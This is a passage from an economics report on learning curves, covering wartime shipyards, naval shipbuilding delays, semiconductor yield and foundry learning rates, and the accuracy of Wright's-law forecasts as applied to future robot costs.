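| 25% | Argote and colleagues, upper figure | 3% | 3.0 times |
| 15% | Argote and colleagues, lower figure | 14% | 1.9 times |
| 6% | Thompson, upper figure | 48% | 1.27 times |
| 4% | Benkard, for the L-1011 | 61% | 1.17 times |
| 3% | Thompson, lower figure | 69% | 1.12 times |
| 0% | Thompson's "may well be zero" | 100% | the same |

The Liberty yards worked almost continuously, so all the shipyard figures for a one-year halt are extrapolations.

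Thompson used better data, built from primary sources in the National Archives, whereas Argote and colleagues, like Rapping, had used the number of shipways as a proxy for capital. He also controlled for changes in the mix of ships. Hours per ship rise when a yard moves from Liberty ships to a more complex type, and in a model that treats all ships alike, that rise can only appear as forgetting. Thompson attributes the unusually volatile labour hours at Calship in mid-1943 to the yard's 30 tankers.

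High rates of forgetting also make the model's stock of experience little more than a measure of recent output. At 25% a month, a yard with steady output never has more than four months' worth of production in that stock. Efficiency that comes from being busy, such as keeping cranes fully used, could then look like recent learning. For these reasons the lower estimates of forgetting are more believable, at least for yards building long runs of similar ships.

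### Learning from other yards

The Liberty yards had good opportunities to learn from one another because they built the same ship for the same customer, and Vickery went from yard to yard telling managers what others were doing better. *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others* (Thornton and Thompson, 2001) used a new data set on wartime shipbuilding and found that learning between yards was a significant source of productivity growth and may have added more than a yard's own experience did. But it also found that each yard's production benefited the others only slightly.

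The two findings are compatible because each yard could learn from so many ships built elsewhere. Economists often describe spillover with a number, θ (theta), which is the share of other producers' output that counts towards a firm's own experience. It is 0 if nothing spills over and 1 if everything does. Calship built 336 Liberty ships and the other yards built about 2,250. If θ were only 0.2, the other yards' ships would have given Calship as much experience as building about 450 more itself, which exceeds the number of Liberty ships it built.

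The policy question is whether firms produce too little because their rivals get some of the benefit. Thornton and Thompson suggest that this problem may be modest. Commercial rivals may share less than these yards did, since the government paid for the ships and had reason to spread good methods.

### Naval yards today

The Liberty programme is a poor model for warships, even those of the same period. The conference paper *Anglo-American Naval Shipbuilding and Industrial Mobilization, 1937-1945* notes that experienced naval builders in the United States and Britain usually built ships in small series.

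American naval yards now take longer to build ships of established designs than they used to. Labs (2026) gave Congress the latest Congressional Budget Office figures in *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs*. Destroyers and submarines took five to six years to build in the 2000s and now take nine to ten. Over the past three years, delays to the DDG-51 class of destroyers have grown by 25 months. Virginia-class attack submarines are running an average of four years late. The price of a DDG-51 rose by 16% after inflation between 2024 and 2025. The Navy has been building both classes for decades, so building times and prices have risen even as cumulative output has grown.

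These figures measure time and price, which can rise for reasons other than labour. CBO (2025) also measured labour hours, comparing planned and actual overhauls of large warships. The Maritime Executive reports that destroyer overhauls took 26% longer than estimated and needed 8% more labour. Repair crews face different damage on every ship, so these results are weak evidence about a construction learning curve, but they suggest that delay is a bigger problem than extra work.

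Low volume is one reason to expect little learning. Yards have delivered an average of 1.1 attack submarines a year over the past two years, although the Navy ordered two a year for most of the past decade. If yards have delivered 25 boats of a class and add 1.1 a year, cumulative output takes 23 years to double. Even a 20% learning rate would then cut labor hours per boat by only about 1% a year, and a few inexperienced crews or late parts could easily outweigh that.

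If yards forget as quickly as Lockheed did, their stock of experience would level off at about 25 months of production, or about 2.3 submarines at the present rate and 4.2 at two a year. On an 80% learning curve, each boat would then take about 21% more hours at the present rate than at two a year. If Thompson's near-zero estimate of forgetting is right, the slower rate would only delay the learning. Liberty ships may be a poor guide to submarines, since a welder who repeats a job every few weeks has less chance to forget it than one who repeats it every year.

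Warships are sometimes built in short series. CBO's *The Navy's New Battleship Program* (2026) estimates that 15 of the Navy's planned battleships would cost about $275 billion through 2056, with the first costing $23 billion and the other 14 averaging $18 billion. A learning rate of about 8% would produce that gap, but the true rate would be lower if the first ship's price includes one-off design work, as is common. Building 15 ships gives fewer than four doublings of cumulative output, compared with more than eight at Calship.

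Design changes can prevent a yard from building each ship faster than the last. Labs lists incomplete designs, and changes the Navy requests after construction begins, among the causes of delay. The first Constellation-class frigate was already 36 months late in 2024, and the price per ship rose by 29% after inflation between 2023 and 2026. In 2025 the Navy turned away from the programme after exercising contract options worth more than $3 billion, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Officials have proposed finishing designs before construction starts. Boeing also kept changing the B-17, but it could spread the cost of each change over hundreds of bombers a month.

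Labs thinks workforce problems are probably the biggest cause of delays in recent years. Nearly all the major yards struggle to hire and keep workers, and a generation of experienced ones has retired or soon will. Inexperience alone cannot explain the delays, because the Liberty yards and Boeing's wartime plant also relied on newcomers. Those plants split the work into small tasks that people repeated many times on nearly identical products. Submarine builders have fewer chances to do this, so they probably depend more on skills that take years to learn and that yards lose when workers leave.

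The Navy is trying to increase output from existing yards and plans to invest about $10 billion in submarine construction, including recruitment, training, suppliers and equipment. More than 20 companies now do outsourced work for the two submarine yards. One of them, Austal, builds and fits out sections that are barged to the main yard, much as Liberty ship workers assembled sections away from the slipways. But about 70% of the suppliers of critical submarine components have no competitors, so a problem at one firm can delay a submarine however efficient the yard becomes. Delays to the DDG-51 and Virginia classes grew slightly between 2025 and 2026, despite substantial spending to reduce them.

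## Learning curves in chip making

Unlike submarine yards, chip makers produce one design in huge numbers, then replace it with a better one within a few years. The industry also gave forecasters the most hopeful precedent, the long fall in the cost of computing associated with Moore's law. Only one of the two sources of that fall is a learning curve in Wright's sense.

### Yield

A chip plant prints patterns of tiny electrical switches, called transistors, layer by layer onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Each wafer holds many copies of the chip. The plant tests them, cuts the wafer up and discards the chips that fail. The yield is the share of chips that work.

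A chip maker usually throws away a bad chip, which costs as much to make as a good one, while an aircraft maker can rework a part that doesn't fit. Yield, the share of chips that work, therefore matters more in chip making than labour hours. Sales of the good chips also have to pay for the plant, and Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new plant at about $20 billion.

The cost of a working chip is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of chips on it that work. Suppose that a plant spends $6,000 on a wafer with room for 600 chips, or $10 for each chip, good or bad:

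| Yield | Working chips per wafer | Cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | $100.00 |
| 30% | 180 | $33.33 |
| 50% | 300 | $20.00 |
| 70% | 420 | $14.29 |
| 90% | 540 | $11.11 |
| 100% | 600 | $10.00 |

Raising the yield from 30% to 90% cuts the cost per working chip by two-thirds, even if the plant spends the same on each wafer. The first 20 percentage points save $13.33 a chip and the last 20 save $3.18. Higher yield alone can't bring the cost below $10 a chip, which is the cost at perfect yield. On an 80% curve, a two-thirds fall takes about five doublings of cumulative output. A second two-thirds fall would need a yield of 270%, and yield can't exceed 100%, so it would have to come from something other than yield.

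Real yields have improved by even more than in this example. Irwin and Klenow (1994) report in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that early in a product's life as many as 90% of chips can fail, and that this share can later drop below 10%. They cite one estimate that American and Japanese makers of a memory chip both had yields of about 2% in 1978, and that by 1982 the Japanese makers had reached 39% and the American makers 26%.

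Yields rise because engineers trace defects to their causes and remove them. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that the chip makers' learning curve came from deliberate work to improve yields and was not a by-product of volume. Higher output gives engineers more failures to study but does not raise yields without that work, so the term *learning by doing* is slightly misleading.

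A firm loses some of this knowledge when it moves production to another plant, as happened with wartime bombers, but it can limit the loss. In 1982, IBM engineers described how the company's plants in Burlington and Sindelfingen measured each cause of lost yield separately and compared the results. Yields rose at both plants.

### One generation and the next

A chip maker can also cut costs by moving to a new generation of chips with smaller features. Making the lines on a chip 30% narrower roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit in a given area, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about a half (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*). Larger wafers also cut the cost per chip by about 30%.

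Suppose the plant in the example moves to such a generation. Finer features often need more printing steps, so assume a wafer now costs $7,200. It holds 1,200 chips, each with as many transistors as an old one. At a yield of 30%, each working chip costs $20, nearly twice as much as a chip from the old process at 90%. Once the new process also reaches 90%, each working chip costs $6.67, 40% less than one from the old process.

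After ten such moves, the cost would be 0.6% of its starting level. Yield doesn't contribute to that decline because it ends each generation at the same 90%, but it does affect how soon each new generation becomes worth using.

The long-run fall in the cost of computing therefore comes mainly from smaller features. According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short economics commentary, the density of chips has doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making them about 32 million times as dense. Even raising yield from 2% to 100% would have cut costs only 50-fold, and a firm can make that gain only once.

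Experience could still have driven the shrinking if firms used what they learned from making one generation of chips to make the next. Irwin and Klenow tested whether firms did this.

### Memory chips

Irwin and Klenow studied DRAM, the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Policy writers at the time usually quoted a learning rate of 28% for chips. Irwin and Klenow traced this figure through a 1983 government report to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 Commerce Department study. The Commerce study compared average prices with total output from 1964 to 1975 and controlled for nothing else.

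Prices are an especially poor guide to cost in this industry, because the first firm to sell a new chip starts with no competitors and may later face up to 20.

To deal with this, Irwin and Klenow used quarterly shipments by 32 firms, along with average selling prices, for seven generations of DRAM sold between 1974 and 1992. They had no data on costs, so they inferred each firm's costs from the price, its market share and an assumed sensitivity of demand to price. They also allowed for firms that sell cheaply early on in order to gain experience. They defined experience as

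E = Q + θ₁·(output of other firms in the same country) + θ₂·(output of firms abroad)

where Q is the firm's own cumulative output, and the other two terms are also cumulative. The two values of θ measure spillover, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as for the shipyards.

Learning rates within individual chip generations ranged from 14% to 29% and averaged 20%, which is also the rate Todd assumes for robots.

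The estimates of θ₁ and θ₂ averaged 0.28 and 0.32. A firm thus learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a chip made by another firm, and it made little difference whether the other firm was in the same country. Japanese firms did not learn faster than others, although many American commentators attributed Japan's success to a steeper learning curve.

Other firms' output still contributed more in total to a firm's learning than its own did, as it may have in the shipyards. If a firm has made a tenth of the world's chips of some generation and both values of θ are 0.3, then for every 10 chips it made, it gains the equivalent of 27 more chips' experience from the 90 that others made. A newcomer with no output gains the equivalent of 30 from all 100. On a 20% curve, the newcomer's costs would be only 7% higher than the established firm's.

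That seems too favorable to newcomers, who have to get their own machines working first. But firms entered and left the market easily. Seven new firms began making DRAM when the 64K generation replaced the 16K, and five dropped out.

This turnover fits the finding that experience carried over weakly from one generation to the next. It made a meaningful difference in only two of the seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M. Irwin and Klenow conclude that the gains from government support may be short-lived, because each product lasts only three to five years. Weak carry-over also makes it hard to argue that experience from making chips decades ago caused today's low costs.

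The 20% average learning rate is more robust than the rates for single generations. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average fell only to 18%, but the rate for 1M chips dropped from 18% to 1% and the rate for 4M chips rose from 19% to 32%. The method can't reliably separate the effect of experience from the effect of time within a single generation.

Another study of DRAM makers, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found weaker learning after accounting for firms selling several kinds of chip at once. It also found that learning is strongest at the start of a product's life, as one would expect from the arithmetic of yield.

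### Foundries

The industry has changed since 1992. Most chip firms now only design chips and pay a separate manufacturer, called a foundry, to make them. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan. Goldberg and colleagues estimated learning in foundries in a working paper first issued in 2024 and revised in February 2026.

Goldberg and colleagues used a trade association's survey of what chip designers paid foundries, with 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers that foundries made for chip designers worldwide and excludes memory chips. They inferred costs from prices using a model of competition, as Irwin and Klenow did. The survey gives each foundry's country but not its name, so the model treats each country as one firm.

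They ran the estimate three times, each time counting more kinds of output as experience. An earlier set of results appears in slides from October 2025, *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025). The learning rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, were:

| Output that counts as experience | October 2025 | February 2026 |
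|---|---|---|
| The foundry's own output of the same technology | 10% (8–11%) | 4.5% (3.6–5.4%) |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12% (8–15%) | 12.4% (6.3–18.1%) |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 44% (21–60%) | 22.3% (16.4–27.9%) |

Goldberg and colleagues prefer the last row. Their revised rate of 22.3% is close to the 20% for memory chips, but it is about half the 44% they estimated four months earlier. Over ten doublings, costs would fall to 0.3% of their original level at the earlier rate and to 8% at the revised one. The estimate depends heavily on how economists model an industry whose costs they cannot see.

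The learning rate rises down the table because of how latecomers price their chips. Taiwan and Japan were the first to offer 90-nanometre chips (a measure of feature size), and their prices fell fast in the early years. China entered later at a lower price, which then fell slowly. This slow decline looks like slow learning if only a foundry's own output counts, but if foreign output counts too, China's low starting price looks like the result of what Taiwan and Japan had already learned.

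The low starting price could have other causes. Goldberg and colleagues control for wages and for any constant subsidy, but they cannot rule out that China subsidised early production in particular. They point out that latecomers in other countries also entered at lower prices, which makes an explanation specific to China less likely.

In the revised estimates, a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer of its own as from a foreign wafer of the same technology. The 22.3% rate therefore applies when everyone's cumulative output doubles. If a foundry has made a tenth of the world's wafers of some technology and it alone doubles its cumulative output, its experience grows by 44% and its costs fall by about 12%, ignoring its other products. Likewise, a robot maker that expands much faster than its rivals should expect its costs to fall by less than the industry's learning rate with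 each doubling of its own cumulative output.

Foundry experience also seems to carry over between technologies better than it did in memory chips. Each wafer a foundry makes in one technology adds about 0.18 of a wafer to its experience in each of the others. TSMC has told investors that one version of its 7-nanometre process would build on what it had learned from the previous version.

Wafer prices probably don't reflect all of the gain from yield learning, which complicates these estimates. Foundries sell wafers, often under contracts that set a minimum yield. One TSMC contract required at least 65% on the first 300 wafers. When yield rises above the minimum, the buyer gets more working chips for the same price.

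Some firms also set prices with a learning curve in mind. Morris Chang, who later founded TSMC, ran the integrated circuit business at Texas Instruments in the late 1960s. He recalled that the firm worked with the Boston Consulting Group on what he called learning curve pricing and cut its price every quarter, even when the market did not demand it. A curve fitted to such prices partly reflects the seller's pricing strategy. Goldberg and colleagues model this behaviour and estimate that Taiwanese prices would have been about 9% higher if foundries had ignored the future benefits of experience.

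### Why chips are an outlier

At Irwin and Klenow's 20% learning rate, cost halves with every 3.1 doublings of cumulative output. Forecasters sometimes say that the cost of computing halves with every 0.2 doublings of effort, compared with about 3 for the economy as a whole. The computing figure would be absurd as a learning curve, because cost would halve five times, a 97% fall, with each doubling of cumulative output. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the cost of Todd's $100,000 robot to less than a millionth of a cent.

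The 0.2 refers to research effort, not to units made. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That 18-fold increase is 4.2 doublings of research effort over 25 doublings of density, or 0.17 per doubling of density, which is close to the forecasters' figure. On average, each doubling of density took about 12% more researchers than the one before.

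As the OECD explains, Bloom and colleagues derive the number of researchers from research spending, which also pays for equipment and materials. The number is therefore not a headcount.

Bloom and colleagues present the chip record as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find, because the industry needed ever more research to keep up the same percentage growth. Equitable Growth objects that steady exponential growth is an odd baseline. It argues that the latest doubling unsurprisingly took 25 times as many researchers as the first, by its figure, since it added 32 million times as much density. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but it does not change the forecast, because costs halve with each doubling of density and each doubling has needed more research than the last.

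Chips do unusually well by this measure. A 12% increase in research effort was enough to achieve the next doubling, mainly because a transistor only has to switch a current. A smaller transistor can do that faster and with less energy, and more of them fit on the same wafer. A robot arm has to lift things, and halving the size of its motors, gears and battery will generally reduce how much it can lift. The chips inside a robot may continue to get cheaper through shrinking, but most of its other parts cannot.

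Moore's law therefore only weakly supports optimistic forecasts of robot costs. The most transferable part of the chip record is the learning rate of about 20% within a generation, which is no better than the rate usually assumed for solar panels or aircraft. Even that rate may be too optimistic for robots, because chip makers started with so much waste. A robot factory that scraps 5% of its parts can save at most about 5% by eliminating scrap. And if experience carries over between robot models as weakly as it did between most generations of memory chips, each redesign would send the maker part of the way back up the learning curve.

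Robots could get much cheaper through research, and AI might supply a great deal of it. Suppose AI raised the cumulative research effort on a product to ten times its present level. If the product's cost halved with every 0.2 doublings of effort, as for chips, it would fall 100,000-fold. If each halving took 3 doublings, as for the whole economy, it would fall by a factor of about 2.2. Robots are mostly motors, metal and batteries, so the economy-wide figure is probably the better starting point.

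## How far learning curves can be trusted as forecasts

Most studies of aircraft, ships and chips explain costs after the fact. A forecaster has to fit the curve early and rely on it, and Lockheed's airliner shows how badly that can go wrong. To measure the typical error, researchers have tested forecasts for dozens of products against historical data.

### Replaying old forecasts

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the yearly cost and output of 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors and solar panels. Their method, called hindcasting, was to stand at some past year, fit a formula using only the data up to that year, forecast the cost in later years and compare the result with what happened. They did this with six formulas:

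| What cost depends on | How well the formula forecast |
|---|---|
| Cumulative output (Wright's law) | Best overall |
| Cumulative output up to the previous year | About as well |
| Time (Moore's law) | Slightly worse far ahead |
| Annual output | Worse a few years ahead |
| Annual and cumulative output together | Worse far ahead |
| Cumulative output and time together | Large, erratic errors, so they dropped it |

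The first five formulas differed little in accuracy. Annual output alone did nearly as well as cumulative output, which suggests that economies of scale account for much of what Wright's law predicts. The failure of the last formula matters most for AI, because a forecaster would want that formula to separate the effect of faster production from the effect of passing time. It fitted past data well, but output and time had risen together, so the data could not show how much of the fall in cost was due to each. A wrong split caused little error until the formula was used to forecast beyond the data.

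Errors grew with the forecasting horizon, h, the number of years ahead. Across the five formulas they followed, roughly,

√|log₁₀(actual cost) − log₁₀(forecast cost)| = 0.17 + 0.025·h

A forecast one year ahead was typically off by about 10%, one ten years ahead by a factor of 1.5, and one twenty years ahead by a factor of nearly 3. If Todd's thousandfold expansion of robot production took twenty years, an error of that size would put his $10,000 robot between about $3,600 and $28,000.

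That range is too narrow because Nagy and colleagues applied Wright's law using actual output, which a forecaster would have to predict. Forecasters often predict output with an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Wagenvoort (2026), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, finds that the standard way of fitting these curves sets the final level too low, and notes that energy forecasts have repeatedly underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions.

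*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues of expert judgement with forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower falls in cost than occurred. This doesn't establish that learning curves are generally too cautious, since people mostly study energy technologies that have succeeded.

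Forecasts can also depend heavily on which years the forecaster uses. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of space launch, forecasts that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. It assumes that cumulative payload grows by 13.3% a year, or about 6.5-fold in fifteen years. For cost to fall nearly 13-fold over the same period, the learning rate must be about 60%, far above the 5% to 40% typical of other products. The rate is this high because the curve became steeper around 2010 and the forecast assumes that it will stay steep. A forecaster using only launches before 2010 would not have predicted the change.

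### Error bars for Wright's law

Most learning-curve forecasts give a single line. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out how wide a band should surround it. They rewrote Wright's law in terms of yearly changes:

change in log cost = −b·(change in log cumulative output) + random shock

A shock might be a jump in the price of a material. In this version its effect on cost is permanent, so the shocks add up instead of cancelling out. If output keeps growing at a steady rate, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, measured in logarithms, is about

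1.37·σ²·(τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the curve. The 1.37 accounts for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years. The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from estimating b from a limited record, and it grows faster because an error in b shifts the forecast in the same direction every year. When the forecast covers more years than the record, this error matters more than the shocks.

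Solar panels have one of the longest records, with 41 years of prices. Their learning rate is 23%, σ is 0.145, and cumulative output has grown so fast that the curve predicts a 70% fall in price over ten years. The formula's 95% range runs from a 91% fall to a 3% fall. With only six years of data and shocks of the same size, the range would run from about one-sixth of the predicted price to six times it, which would include a rise in price. A maker of humanoid robots is closer to the six-year case.

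The band widens further if output grows faster than it did over the years used to fit the curve. Tripling the growth rate makes the τ²/m term nine times as large, because any error in b is multiplied by more doublings.

Lafond and colleagues tested their method on 51 products, using six years of data for each forecast and looking up to twenty years ahead. The errors were about as large as the theory predicted. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) had found much the same when they tested Moore's law on 53 technologies. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of this work at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford.

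Lafond and colleagues took their series from published learning-curve studies and kept only products with significant improvement and growing output. The error bars therefore apply only to products like these and don't account for the risk that a new robot never gets much cheaper.

In these tests, Wright's law beat Moore's law only slightly. Alberth (2008) had found Wright's law far better, but Lafond and colleagues got results closer to those of Nagy and colleagues. Both teams attribute the similar performance to steady growth in output, which makes the two laws equivalent.

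Annual output fluctuates, but adding it up smooths out most of the variation. If annual output grows at an average rate g with random swings of size s, the swings in the growth of cumulative output are only about s·√tanh(g/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. At 10% growth, that is 22% of s. In the data on primary aluminium, the growth of annual output varied by about 26 percentage points from year to year, and the growth of cumulative output by only 4. Because cumulative output grows so smoothly, it is hard to distinguish from a simple time trend.

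The near-tie is therefore no evidence that the two laws would agree if production expanded suddenly. Nagy and colleagues point out that telling the laws apart requires products whose output did not grow exponentially, and their database had too few of these.

### Why some products learn faster

Learning rates vary widely among the 51 products. The rate is 5% for wind turbines, 11% for polystyrene, 23% for solar panels and 38% for DRAM memory chips. The DRAM rate is well above the 20% that Irwin and Klenow found within a single generation of chips, because the 37-year record also includes the gains from moving to smaller features.

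*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers an explanation based on how a product's parts depend on one another. In its model, a product has many components, each with its own cost. An engineer picks one component at random and tries a new version, which changes the cost of that component and of every component that depends on it. The engineer keeps the change only if the total cost of these components falls.

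In the simplest case, a product has one component, and each attempt to improve it yields a new cost that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, an attempt beats it with probability c, and a successful attempt cuts it by c/2 on average, so the average reduction per attempt is about c²/2. As the cost falls, improvements become rarer and smaller. The cost ends up inversely proportional to the number of attempts, which is a power law like Wright's.

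When each change affects d components, a success requires the whole group to improve, which is less likely. The exponent becomes

b = 1/(γ·d)

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ·d is 1, each doubling of attempts cuts cost by 50%. At 3, the cut is about 21%, close to the classic 80% curve, and at 6 it is about 11%. The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate, so a product with thousands of independent parts could improve faster than one with ten tightly connected parts.

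In real designs, some components are harder to improve than others, and the hardest come to dominate the cost. If there are many of these bottlenecks, cost falls steadily. If there is only one, cost barely moves for long periods and then drops suddenly, so a curve fitted to a flat stretch will give the wrong forecast. This suggests that the hand, or another tightly connected part, could slow the fall in a robot's cost.

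McNerney and colleagues suggest testing the model by measuring d from engineering charts that show which parts affect which, but the test is difficult because γ is hard to measure separately. They also assume that engineers try changes at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, and concede that an intelligent designer should do better. The model relates cost to the number of attempts at improvement, so it predicts Wright's law only if attempts grow in proportion to cumulative output.

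### When output is the effect

Some of the measured learning rates are implausibly high. In the 51-product data, the cost of isopropyl alcohol, a solvent, fell by about 4% a year while cumulative output grew by only 2.3% a year. Fitting Wright's law to these numbers gives a learning rate of 69%, but doubling the cumulative output of a common chemical is unlikely to cut its cost by more than two-thirds. The cost probably fell for other reasons, but Wright's law relates cost only to cumulative output, so the fit ties the whole fall to a small increase in output.

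Causation can also run backwards, since cheaper goods sell more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a model by the economist William Nordhaus to show how the two problems combine. Suppose that cost really follows

C = C₀·X^(-b)·e^(-at)

so that it falls both with cumulative output X and with time, at a rate a. Demand grows by itself at a rate d, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by ε%. Anyone who then fits Wright's law without a time trend will estimate an exponent of

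(a + b·d) / (d + a·ε)

instead of b. If the true learning rate is 10%, cost also falls by 3% a year, demand grows by 10% a year and ε = 1, the fitted learning rate is 21%. If experience has no effect at all, so that b = 0, the formula still gives a learning curve, as in the earlier example of solar panels.

In a 2012 simulation, Thompson let cost depend only on time and on random shocks that persisted from one period to the next, and let demand respond to price. Regressions on the simulated data still found an effect of experience. He argues that direct evidence has never adequately supported inferring a theory of organisational learning from a correlation between cost and quantity.

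Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Funk and Magee that found large technical improvements in products not yet on sale. They also cite Magee and colleagues (2016), who found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience was not growing exponentially. But the 2016 study measured experience by patents, so it is a weak test of a law based on units produced.

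### The war as a natural experiment

Separating cause from effect requires output that changes for reasons unrelated to cost. The Second World War came close to meeting this condition, because the American government ordered weapons in response to events at the front. In March 1942, its War Production Board revised its contracting rules to put speed of delivery first and drop price as a criterion. A government review in 1943 stated that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

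Wartime output also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so it did not simply rise with time. Production of one Ford armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling, but at Boeing, hours per plane rose when B-17 production slowed. Lafond and colleagues find across their data that current output makes little difference once they account for cumulative output and time.

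They assembled three sets of data. The first has monthly labour hours for 152 series, of which 124 are for aircraft, 23 are mostly for Ford vehicles and engines, and 5 are for ships. The second has an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has price indices for the army's contracts. For each set they estimated how much costs fell with cumulative output and how much they fell with each month that passed:

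| Data | Exponent on cumulative output | Learning rate | Time trend, per month | Time trend's share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 0.217 | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.055 | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.106 | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

Experience therefore seems to lower costs, but accounts for only about half of the fall in cost. Its effect on unit cost is also much smaller than its effect on labour hours. Lafond and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. The labour data come mostly from aircraft production, which improved unusually fast, and new machinery may have reduced labour hours more than cost.

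The labour result is the most precise, and adding a time trend reduces its exponent on experience only from 0.253 to 0.217. The exponent for unit costs falls from 0.098 to 0.055. For contract prices, neither experience nor the time trend is statistically significant when both are in the equation. When Lafond and colleagues gave each branch of the army its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the margin of error was wide. They had already left out the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, because its prices rose.

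The war only partly separated experience from time. In the labour data the correlation between the two was 0.81, compared with more than 0.9 in a well-known study of chemicals. The results also depend on how much each industry had made before the war, which Lafond and colleagues had to estimate. With other plausible estimates, the time trend often had a bigger role, though never more than about 70%.

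The labour result may also be biased, because officials chose which plants received aircraft orders, even if total orders depended on the war. If they favoured plants that were already improving quickly, the regression would overstate how much those plants learned from their extra output.

### Plants with no slack

Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, finds signs that standard learning-curve regressions on wartime aircraft production pick up differences in productivity that existed before the extra orders arrived. To avoid this, he relies on the fact that strategy decided whether the country needed more bombers or more fighters. For each production line, he predicts monthly output from the number of aircraft of the same broad type that all the other plants made. A surge in bomber production elsewhere suggests that the air force wanted bombers, but it is not evidence of how efficient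 this plant was.

Using this predictor, which economists call an instrument, Ilzetzki estimates that each 1% increase in demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of 1%. He measures productivity as aircraft produced for a given amount of labour and capital, and adjusts for how intensively plants used their machines, so hiring more people or running extra shifts does not count as a gain. If the same relation held for large changes, doubling demand would raise productivity by about 26%.

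The gains were concentrated in plants that were already near their limits. Plants that used their capacity more fully at the start of the war had 60% to 100% more productivity growth in the year after a rise in demand. The pattern held whether Ilzetzki measured pressure by shift use, weekly hours per worker or local labour scarcity. He calls this "learning by necessity", because a plant with no idle machines to bring into use has to find a better way of working to meet new orders.

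According to the records, the busy plants moved about 10% of their production hours to outside suppliers in the six months after a rise in demand, while plants with spare capacity did not outsource more. The busy plants also kept absenteeism and resignations down better than other plants. Some evidence suggests that they replaced near-handmade production with production lines sooner.

The instrument is valid only if production at other plants affects a given plant solely through demand. But Boeing, Douglas and Vega shared improvements to the B-17 through a joint committee, so a plant could have learned directly from production elsewhere. Some of the effect that Ilzetzki attributes to demand may therefore come from this shared learning. This would make little difference to a forecast for a whole industry, but would matter a good deal to a single firm deciding whether to expand.

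Ilzetzki's evidence supports the claim that demand can make producers more efficient, but it weakens the idea that making more units is enough to do so. Building the same number of aircraft led to more learning in plants under strain. A learning rate taken from wartime plants will therefore probably overstate the gains in factories with plenty of spare capacity.

### Ten doublings in a year

The wartime estimates make it possible to work out what happens when production expands much faster than before. Using the labour coefficients, the share of the original hours left after cumulative output has grown X-fold in t months is

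X^(-0.217) · e^(-0.022·t)

Ten doublings multiply output by 1,024, and the first factor becomes 0.22. If they take 36 months, the time trend contributes a factor of 0.45, and about 10% of the original hours remain. If they take 12 months, the time trend contributes only 0.77, and about 17% remain. The same calculation for all three sets of data gives:

| Share left after ten doublings | In 36 months | In 12 months | With no time for the trend to work |
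|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 10% | 17% | 22% |
| Unit costs | 59% | 65% | 68% |
| Contract prices | 42% | 46% | 48% |

A plain Wright's law, fitted to the same labour data without a time trend, has a learning rate of 20%. It predicts that hours per unit will fall to 10% of their initial level after ten doublings of cumulative output, however long those doublings take. That is correct at the wartime pace, at which cumulative output in the labour data took about 35 months on average to double ten times. At three times that pace, the plant would need about 60% more hours per unit than the plain curve predicts.

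For unit costs, the error looks small over three years, but it grows when the doublings that once took decades happen in a few years. If ten doublings take twenty years and the wartime unit-cost coefficients apply throughout, the time trend lowers costs by about 5% a year, which may be too fast for peacetime, and 26% of the original cost remains at the end. An analyst who fits Wright's law to those twenty years will find a learning rate of 13% and forecast that the next ten doublings will again leave 26%. If AI compresses those doublings into two years and the time trend stays at 5% a year, 62% will remain, and the product will cost 2.4 times as much as forecast.

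AI might also speed up the time trend. In the labour example, a trend running twice as fast would leave 13% of the hours after 12 months, and one running three times as fast would leave 10%, the same as in the slow expansion. A forecaster who applies an old learning rate to a sudden expansion is therefore assuming that the causes of the time trend will speed up as much as production does.

Nobody has measured the causes of the trend well, and Lafond and colleagues had no product-level figures for capital or research. AI could plausibly accelerate the research behind part of the trend, especially where engineers can test ideas on a computer. But the 2.2% monthly trend in wartime labour hours probably also reflects new equipment, like the cranes and welding machines added at the Liberty yards. The part that comes from equipment would speed up only if factories could get equipment faster.

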